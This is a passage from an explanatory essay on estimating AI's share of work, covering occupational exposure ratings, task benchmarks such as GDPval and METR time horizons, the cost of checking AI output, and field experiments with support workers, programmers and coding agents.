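Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga used three AI models to rate every task for less than $100 of computing, but ratings depend heavily on which model is used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 rule and identical tasks to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and agreement on a task's category was as low as 57%. Across American counties, higher exposure was associated with significant job losses under one model's ratings, and with a gain too small to distinguish from zero under another's.

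In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin suggests that the models disagree partly because "exposure" has no settled meaning and could mean that AI can do part of a task, that workers will produce more, or that jobs will disappear. The pattern of disagreement fits this explanation. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the AI company Cohere's research lab, point out that the models differed most on supervisors and on jobs that mix mental and physical work, where it is hardest to say what AI would have to do.

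*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether developers could train AI to do them through trial and error. The occupation scores from three recent models have correlations of about 0.97, which shows that the scores rise and fall together but not that the models agree on how much work is exposed. If one model gave every occupation exactly a third of another's score, their correlation would be 1, but their estimates of exposed work would differ threefold.

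Agreement rates can mislead too. Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. Since each group put only about 15% of tasks in that category, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by assigning the label at random at that rate. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Including E2 tasks at half weight raised it to 0.59.

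The human ratings also have problems. The raters mostly judged general activities without knowing the occupation. For example, online merchants and casino cashiers both "execute sales or other financial transactions," but the cashiers hand over cash in person. The raters also came from a narrow range of occupations, so they were often guessing about jobs they had never done.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) found no general tendency for AI models to overrate AI in a job related to exposure rating, judging AI's answers to workplace tasks. It compared 33 versions of AI judges with people who had worked in the relevant occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, and 29 of the 33 gave lower scores than the workers on average. Exposure raters have less to go on than these judges, since they see only a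 sentence describing the task and no answer.

### Old ratings and new ones

The 2023 ratings are still widely used, although the models they describe are long out of date. Lund and colleagues note that policy studies keep building on the ratings without the cautions that originally came with them. AI can now do many tasks that were rated E0 for a text-only chatbot, such as reviewing photographs of damaged property.

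New ratings aren't always higher, even though AI progress should raise them. In the study by Mouchel and colleagues, average exposure rose from 0.35 in the 2023 ratings to 0.47 when the seven models got only the updated rule. It fell to 0.31 when the same models also got news articles, research and details of working conditions, and had to break each task into steps. The extra material and instructions lowered the average by 0.16, which is more than the 0.12 rise that came with three years of AI progress and a new set of raters.

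Scores for some individual occupations changed much more. In a version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues partly fitted to records of what people use Claude for, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and pediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. The drop for pediatricians reflects a change in how tasks were rated, not a decline in AI's ability to help them. The new raters had to decide which step takes up most of the time in each task, and for a pediatrician that step is often examining a child.

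### Checks against use and rival indexes

If the ratings are accurate, we would expect people to use AI more for highly rated tasks. Mouchel and colleagues checked this with records of Claude use, which are an imperfect measure. Given one task for which people have used Claude and another for which they haven't, the 2023 ratings score the used task higher about 77% of the time, counting ties as half, and the new ratings do so 79–82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

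That is less impressive than it looks, because the company's measure of use leaves out tasks rated E0 in 2023. As *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out, a measure built partly from exposure ratings can't independently confirm them. Among the tasks rated feasible in 2023, the 2023 ratings distinguished a used task from an unused one only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The new ratings did so 64–67% of the time, so they do contain some information about which desk tasks people give to AI.

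Use is an imperfect standard as well. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use, and people may use other companies' products for the rest. Some tasks with recorded use had low ratings, often because AI helped with paperwork that was only a small part of the task, which doesn't halve the time the whole task takes.

Chopra and colleagues compared an index built from their own ratings with Claude use. They sorted the states into three groups on each measure, and 69% of states landed in the same group on both. The index covers only technology occupations and puts exposure at 2.2% of pay. The comparison therefore does little to test the 11.7% figure, most of which comes from administrative, financial and professional work.

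The ratings seem to depend largely on whether a task involves physical work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that this distinction predicts with 81% accuracy whether GPT-4 rated a task E0 in 2023, and that adding their measures of judgment and regulation didn't improve the prediction. Rai, in a working paper comparing three indexes, concludes that the 2023 ratings and an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans are largely new labels for how cognitive a job is. Such ratings can distinguish accountants from roofers, but they don't measure how much of an accountant's work AI can do, and the estimates of capacity differ on that question.

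The index by Felten and colleagues ranks occupations but doesn't measure what share of work AI could do. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they asked 2,000 online workers whether various uses of AI, such as image recognition, could help with each of 52 human abilities. They then adjusted the scores so that the average occupation got zero.

Frank and others compared a decade of exposure indexes and found that the scores were only weakly correlated and sometimes moved in opposite directions, according to Lund and colleagues. One reason is that the indexes cover different technologies. The overall score in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which covers several kinds of automation, has a correlation of only 0.05 with an older index of exposure to robots, but the part of the Atlas that covers physical work has a correlation of 0.72 with it. Different technologies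 don't explain all the disagreement, though. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that Gimbel and others compared seven leading indexes and found that they differed most on the most exposed occupations.

### From exposed tasks to work AI could do

If AI cut the time for all of the exposed work in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate by exactly 50%, it would save 20.1% of working time, not 40.2%, because workers would still do the other half. The saving would be larger if AI did nearly all of some tasks. Eloundou and colleagues say that in their own trial ratings, AI could do the core of the work or almost all of it in most of the tasks that met the threshold. But the ratings also leave out some of the help that AI can give, because a task that AI would speed up by 40% counts as zero.

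Arnon's estimate comes closer to measuring automation because it uses ratings of how much of a task AI could do. By those ratings, AI could do 90–99% of the work with little oversight in jobs that make up more than a quarter of American employment, but it could do all of the work in only about 1%. Workers in the first group would spend their time doing the remaining work and checking what AI did, which could take a while if mistakes have serious consequences.

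O*NET's task lists also omit some work. An online merchant might spend an hour a day noticing that a supplier has become unreliable, or working out with a partner who will do what. Lund and colleagues argue that task lists miss this kind of unwritten knowledge, along with relationships and the way one task leads into another. If a fifth of the merchant's time goes on unlisted work that AI can't do, an exposure of 0.5 should be 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks doesn't describe most work properly.

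An exposure rating also doesn't show whether using AI would be worth the cost. Svanberg and others found in 2024 that only 23% of the exposed tasks they studied, which involved computer vision, were worth automating. Arnon applies that percentage to every exposed task, which reduces the 40% to just under 10%. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga object that computer vision often needs cameras and custom hardware, while AI for desk work needs only an internet connection. They are right that 23% is probably too low for desk work, especially when the AI costs a few percent of what a person would. But they don't offer another percentage, and firms still have to connect AI to their own systems and check its output.

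## Tests on real work tasks

Several research groups have given AI work tasks and scored its output, rather than rating descriptions of the tasks. Their results differ even more than the exposure ratings do. Models from the second half of 2025 passed more than 70% of 90-minute tasks in one test and 2.5% of freelance projects in another. Much of the gap is due to differences in what the tests count as a task and as a pass.

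### Competing with an expert

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector it took about five occupations with the highest total pay, skipping any in which fewer than 60% of the tasks were digital. GPT-4o sorted the O*NET task lists into digital and non-digital tasks.

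People in those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and an expert's finished product. The published scores cover 220 of the tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these, which costs $361 at median wages.

Other experts in the same occupation then compared the human's work with the AI's, without labels, and said which was better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, and that much disagreement tends to pull every score toward 50%.

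Losing to an expert doesn't make a piece of work useless. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at the tasks GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% in the worse category, which covers things like a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost about 61% of the time, and 29% of that is 18% of everything it produced. The same model on the same tasks therefore scores 39% if it has to beat an expert and around 82% if its work only has to be usable. (This assumes that all of its wins were usable, though a bad report can beat a worse one.)

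GDPval requests spell out what the client wants and where to find the information. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to look in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The test excludes tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down.

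### Usable without edits

An MIT team (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a manager would accept an AI's answer as it stood, without comparing it to a human's. Their paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, reported preliminary results in March from more than 17,000 evaluations of over 3,000 tasks. The July version covers 60,845 evaluations of 6,648 tasks.

The team kept the 63% of O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these into short written cases that included all the information needed for an answer. The team then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means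 it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that.

Across all the models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, about 50% got at least an 8 and 27% got a 9. The best models did better than this, and newer ones did better still. In the March version, success on tasks that take a person three to four hours rose from about 50% for the best models of mid-2024 to about 65% for those of the third quarter of 2025. In the July version, success on 90-minute tasks rose from roughly 60% to just over 70% between the same two periods.

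Mertens and colleagues project that the best models will reach success rates of 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030. In March, they had projected 80–95% by 2029. Both projections extend the trend of 2024 and 2025, and the researchers regard them as upper bounds because spending on computing may not keep growing so fast. Success rates were rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that continued, the best models of late 2026 would pass about 80% of 90-minute tasks, but the newest model tested is from August 2025.

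By occupation, AI did best in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and worst in legal work, at just under 50%. The test includes only the part of each job that someone can do in writing, such as drafting a maintenance plan, so neither these scores nor the total measures physical work such as repairing a boiler.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a much harder test. Its 240 projects come from freelancers who had done similar paid work in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project took a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

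Manus, the best agent in the first round, passed 2.5% of the projects. Agents often left work unfinished, handed in damaged files or produced something no client would pay for. That result is more than a year old, and agents have improved a lot since, so it is a better guide to how hard whole projects are than to what AI can do now.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before AI starts to fail at it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most can be scored by a program instead of a person. METR pays skilled people to attempt them and records how long they take when they succeed. It then fits a curve for each model, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

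$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

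According to Mertens and colleagues, METR's original paper put the horizon of the best mid-2024 models at 8 to 15 minutes. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, roughly twice the February figure.

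The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 60 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but hardly change how fast horizons double. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

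Few employers would be happy with work that fails half the time. METR (2026) gives the task length for any other success rate *p* as

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.6, and the formula then gives 18 minutes for 90% success and about 20 seconds for 99%. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation from the curve. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability properly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

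A 50% success rate could mean that AI always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, or that it has an even chance on each one. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found a pattern in between, with the model always succeeding on about a third, always failing on another third and getting mixed results on the remainder. A firm that could tell in advance which tasks the model would reliably complete could hand them over without checking much.

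### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the AI agents used by the company's researchers finish tasks without human help. In October, they did so for an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

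These are tasks that somebody needed done, which is a big advantage over a test. But researchers choose what to delegate, and they presumably keep the tasks they expect agents to fail at. If they delegate 60 of every 100 tasks and agents finish 46% of those, agents finish about 28% of the total. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate since March. Some of the rise could come from researchers learning which tasks not to delegate, but they may also have given better agents harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

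"Without any human help" is a strict standard. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days, so the price ratio for this kind of work could be far above the lowest ratios in the revenue calculation.

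### Why the scores differ

| Test | Tasks | Who or what decides | Pass mark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single pieces of work, about 7 hours each | Experts in the same job | At least as good as an expert's version | 47.6% | 70.9% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Short written cases, mostly 1 to 10 hours | People who have done the job | Usable without edits | 60% on 90-minute tasks | Just over 70% |
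| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects, about 29 hours each | Evaluators standing in for a client | A client would accept it | 2.5% | – |
| METR | Software tasks | Mostly automatic scoring | The result works | 50% at 8–15 minutes | 50% at about 12 hours |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of 2 to 4 hours that staff delegated | OpenAI's estimate | Finished without help | 23% | 46% |

A project can fail because of one bad part. Suppose a freelance job consists of ten pieces of work, and AI has a 70% chance of getting each one right. If the client needs all ten, the chance of success is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%. That is close to the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though the match is partly luck, since real projects don't divide so neatly and an agent can go back and fix mistakes. Still, the example shows that a 70% score on single tasks is compatible with a score of a few percent on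 projects.

Mertens and colleagues disagree more directly with METR. In the MIT data, a 60% success rate falls to about 53% when tasks take ten times as long. With the steeper curve in METR's original data, it would fall to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues found that METR's very short tasks don't explain the difference. Errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain it. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason is that software tasks have definite right answers, while much office work has many acceptable ones.

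That is probably part of the explanation, but the MIT test also requires only a few hundred words whether the task supposedly takes one hour or twenty, so AI never has to stay on track through a long piece of work. The typical 20-hour task presumably involves phone calls, spreadsheets and rethinking that don't fit in the answer. The flat curve may therefore reflect how well AI writes short answers more than how well it does long jobs.

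Comparing rates of progress requires accounting for how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. In the July results, the task length that AI can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with about every four months in METR's. But the July curve is flatter, so each doubling raises the success rate on any particular task by only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 on METR's curve. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

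AI also does better when success is easy to verify, partly because developers can train it on such tasks by trial and error. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its test. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

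### When checking stops paying

Suppose a bookkeeper spends 60 minutes writing a monthly summary for each client. AI can draft one almost instantly for a few cents, and 70% of its drafts are good enough to send. The bookkeeper doesn't know which ones, so she has to check every draft, and she writes the summary herself when the draft is bad. If checking takes *R* minutes, her average time per summary is

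$$R + 0.3 \times 60 = R + 18$$

Using AI saves time only if this is below 60 minutes, so it stops paying when checking takes 42 minutes.

| Checking time per draft | Average time per summary | Change in working time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 minutes | 70% less |
| 15 minutes | 33 minutes | 45% less |
| 30 minutes | 48 minutes | 20% less |
| 42 minutes | 60 minutes | None |
| 50 minutes | 68 minutes | 13% more |

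In general, if the AI costs almost nothing, using it is worthwhile when the share of drafts that pass is larger than the share of the full working time needed to check one. Patwardhan and colleagues applied this reasoning to measured times. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of AI work, or 27% of the 404 minutes needed to do the task themselves. A model with a win rate below about 27% should therefore slow them down. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, did slow the work, and o4-mini, at 29.1%, made it only 2% faster.

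GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as an expert and at 1/474 of the cost. When the expert's time to review the output and redo failed work is included, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone and cost about 15% less. With GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% and the same timings, it would be about 1.75 times as fast. The expert accounts for nearly all of the remaining time, so making the AI cheaper would hardly reduce the total cost.

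These sums can understate AI's usefulness. A bad draft may need only 20 minutes of fixing, which would raise the bookkeeper's limit from 42 minutes to 54. If her boss reads every summary anyway, some of the checking isn't extra work.

She could also ask for another draft instead of writing the summary herself. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of being good and each check took 15 minutes, she would need about 21 minutes on average to get a good one. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate a similar gain from retrying, with GPT-5 becoming 1.39 times as fast as an expert. METR's results are a reason for caution, because the AI fails some tasks every time, and on those she would keep checking bad drafts until she gave up.

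Missed mistakes are a bigger worry. If she spends 15 minutes checking each draft and misses one bad draft in ten, 3% of her summaries go out with a serious error. She saves 27 minutes on each summary, so AI stops saving time overall if each of these errors takes more than 15 hours to fix. Only errors beyond those she would make without AI count against it. Fifteen hours is a lot for an error in a monthly summary, but little compared with the harm that a wrong drug dose or a faulty bridge could do.

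### From a pass rate to a share of work

A pass rate of 70% doesn't mean AI can do 70% of the work. With 15 minutes of checking, the bookkeeper saves 45% of her time on summaries. If summaries take up a fifth of her week, AI saves her 9% of her total time.

The same problem arises for the whole economy. If American workers earn about $15 trillion a year, people in GDPval's occupations earn about a fifth of it. Multiplying that fifth by GPT-5.2's 70.9% gives 14%, but this isn't the share of American work that AI can do. People in these occupations also hold meetings, deal with clients and work out what needs doing, none of which the test covers. The calculation also leaves out any work AI can do in the other four fifths of the economy. Unlike Davidson's scale, GDPval and the MIT test don't weight each task by what people earn from doing it.

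Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to a share of work, but it covers only the company's own AI research and development. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of that work, weighted by how long the work would take people, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure is based partly on Claude's own ratings, and few workplaces are better suited to using AI than Anthropic, which makes Claude.

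Pass rates can also understate what AI could do, because most tests use a model with little or no customization. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by giving it general instructions to check its work and formatting. A firm that made automation a priority for a year, as Davidson's definition of capacity allows, could do much more, such as connecting the AI to its records, breaking projects into parts that are easy to check, and no longer using AI for the tasks it always gets wrong.

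## Field experiments

A field experiment measures how AI changes the amount of work people finish, after accounting for the time they spend checking and redoing its output. An employer gives an AI tool to some workers and not to others, and researchers compare how much work the two groups finish. A test score doesn't measure checking time, but a bookkeeper who checks AI drafts saves time only if she can check them quickly. The price of the tool doesn't affect the comparison. If support workers solve 15% more problems with AI, the gain is the same whether their employer gets the tool free or pays $1,000 a month per worker.

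The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have done equally well without AI. Keen workers often ask for new tools first, and they may be more productive anyway. Assigning the tool at random, such as by coin toss, makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measures.

Most trials report a gain in output per hour. The hours that AI frees are the hours people would no longer need in order to produce the same output. If output per hour rises by a fraction *g*,

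$$\text{share of hours freed} = 1 - \frac{1}{1+g}$$

A worker who solves 2 problems an hour needs 20 hours to solve 40. If AI raises her rate by 15%, to 2.3 an hour, she needs 17.4 hours, so AI frees 13% of her time. A gain of 26% frees about 21%. Trials that time individual tasks measure the hours directly.

### Support workers and programmers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer support workers at a large American software company, most of them in the Philippines. Of these workers, 1,636 got an AI assistant, starting in late 2020. It was built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. During customer chats, it suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore.

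Workers with the assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, and workers who never got it solved 1.7. That looks like a gain of 47%, but the first group was already solving 2.0 an hour before the assistant arrived. Managers had chosen who got it and when, so this wasn't a randomized trial. The researchers instead compared each worker's change in output with that of colleagues who didn't have the assistant yet, and the gain shrank to 15%. (A small randomized pilot gave similar results.)

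The average chat took only 8.5% less time. The rest of the gain came mostly from workers handling more chats at once, which would not have shown up in a study that timed single chats. The least skilled workers solved 30% more problems an hour, while the most skilled gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of a similar assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also suggests that AI can disrupt how the best workers do their jobs.

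When the software broke down, workers who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, because they had learned from its suggestions. Part of the gain therefore came from training people, so not all of it should be counted as work done by AI.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest early evidence on programmers. It combines three trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies gave randomly chosen developers GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code as a person typed. The researchers counted pull requests, in which a developer submits code for colleagues to review and add to a larger program.

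Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, but the estimate is rough. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%, so Copilot could have freed between 6% and 32% of their hours. The separate estimates for the three companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture abandoned a fourth trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Including a cautious estimate from that trial lowered the overall gain to 21%.

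The 26% gain also applies only to developers who used the tool. In each company, 30–40% of developers never tried it, although it ran inside software they already used. The researchers roughly divided the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in how many people used Copilot. If two thirds of a team use it and they gain 26%, the whole team's output rises by about 17%, which frees 15% of its hours. The figure for users is more useful for estimating capacity than the whole-team figure, which better reflects use.

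Microsoft's trial ended early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted one.

### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

METR, which also measures AI's time horizons, ran a trial in early 2025 that had the opposite result (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on the same large open-source programs for an average of five years. The developers listed jobs they needed to do, such as fixing a bug. The jobs took about two hours on average, and for almost every one, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

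A developer can inflate a count of pull requests by splitting the same work into more of them. This design avoids that problem. The developers defined the jobs before the coin toss, so using AI couldn't inflate the number of jobs.

Across 246 jobs, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed the cut had been 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

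The developers could tell long jobs from short ones, and their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them could contain errors just as large.

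The slowdown is less general than the misjudgment. These developers knew their programs extremely well, the programs averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI lacked a lot of knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings and thought better AI might soon speed up even these developers.

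### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. In results published in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

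METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from joining.

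Holding back a few tasks from a trial can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a saving of 67%. If she keeps the two big tasks out of the trial, researchers will find a saving of 10%.

Timing tasks also became harder. Developers often turn to another task while an AI agent works on the first, which makes it unclear how long either took. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

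METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems right, though turning down $50 an hour shows only that developers expected AI to save them a lot of time, and developers in the first trial had expected that too.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone is assigned the same tasks. It could also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each developer works entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part. In the meantime, METR has run a survey, a method it calls "flawed but useful" (METR, 2026).

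### AI agents at work

The early trials tested assistants, which make suggestions for a person to act on, whereas agents carry out several steps themselves. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the largest study of coding agents so far, covers Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in the first four months of 2026. Engineers who started using an agent in early January merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. A 24% gain would free about 19% of their hours.

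The agents were not assigned at random, so the researchers estimated what users would have done without them from the output of engineers who never used either tool. As a check, they reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and correctly found almost no effect. But a team finishing a big product in the spring could still have distorted the result. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

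Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. Some of that difference is probably because engineers use agents more often in weeks when they have a lot of code to write.

The gain didn't clearly fade over the four months, although an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found that its effect had disappeared by the third month. Microsoft's engineers had already had access to the ordinary version of Copilot for years, so the gain came on top of any from older AI. If ordinary Copilot had raised output by 26% and agents added another 24%, together they would have raised it by 56% and freed 36% of hours. This is only a rough guess, because the two estimates come from different people and different years, and pull requests may have become smaller.

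Alibaba tested an AI agent in a randomized trial. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analyzed 680,676 customer service chats handled by 647 workers in August 2024. For about half the workers, the agent took the standardized chats it was supposed to be able to handle, which were only 5.8% of the total. These workers supervised the agent, took over when necessary, and handled all other chats as before. Monitoring software also passed a chat to the worker if the agent was stuck or the customer was getting annoyed.

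| What happened to the AI's chats | Share of them | Length compared with similar chats handled by people | Customer rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| Software passed on a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |

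Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem after a chat that the AI finished alone than after one with a person, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as often, though they liked it less. But it finished only 35% of the 5.8% of chats, or about 2% of all chats.

Average length fell by 3.2% across all chats. Most of the fall came from the 94% of chats that people handled, because workers with fewer chats open gave each one more attention. Length is an imperfect measure of the work saved, since these workers handle about three chats at once and may only need to glance at a chat that AI finishes alone.

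Job interviews are a clearer case of AI replacing a person in a task. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters still evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and the people hired were no less productive. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to AI or to a person, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), which quotes an earlier version of the study, reports that 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days.

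The AI did the whole interview, so it saved recruiters all the time they would have spent talking to applicants. The 12% measures the quality of its interviews, which were more consistent than the recruiters' and seem to have brought out more useful information. But applicants have to cooperate, and in two other hiring trials described in *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the people invited to an AI interview completed it.

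The evidence for other office jobs is thinner. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized experiment in which consultants, data analysts and managers were paid to complete assigned tasks. AI raised their earnings by $0.83 a minute on ordinary analytical tasks. On tasks that involved several steps with other tools, the gain was $0.18 a minute, too small to distinguish from zero.

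### Startups that know where to use AI

If AI saves time on one task, a firm doesn't necessarily produce more. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes one of the few trials that follow whole firms, in this case 515 fast-growing startups. All the firms got access to leading AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on running a business.

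Firms that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labor didn't change. The revenue figure is weak evidence of how much work AI did, because most of the gain came from the top tenth of the firms, and firms this small can double their revenue by signing one customer. One went from nothing to $40,000 of revenue during the ten-week program, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*.

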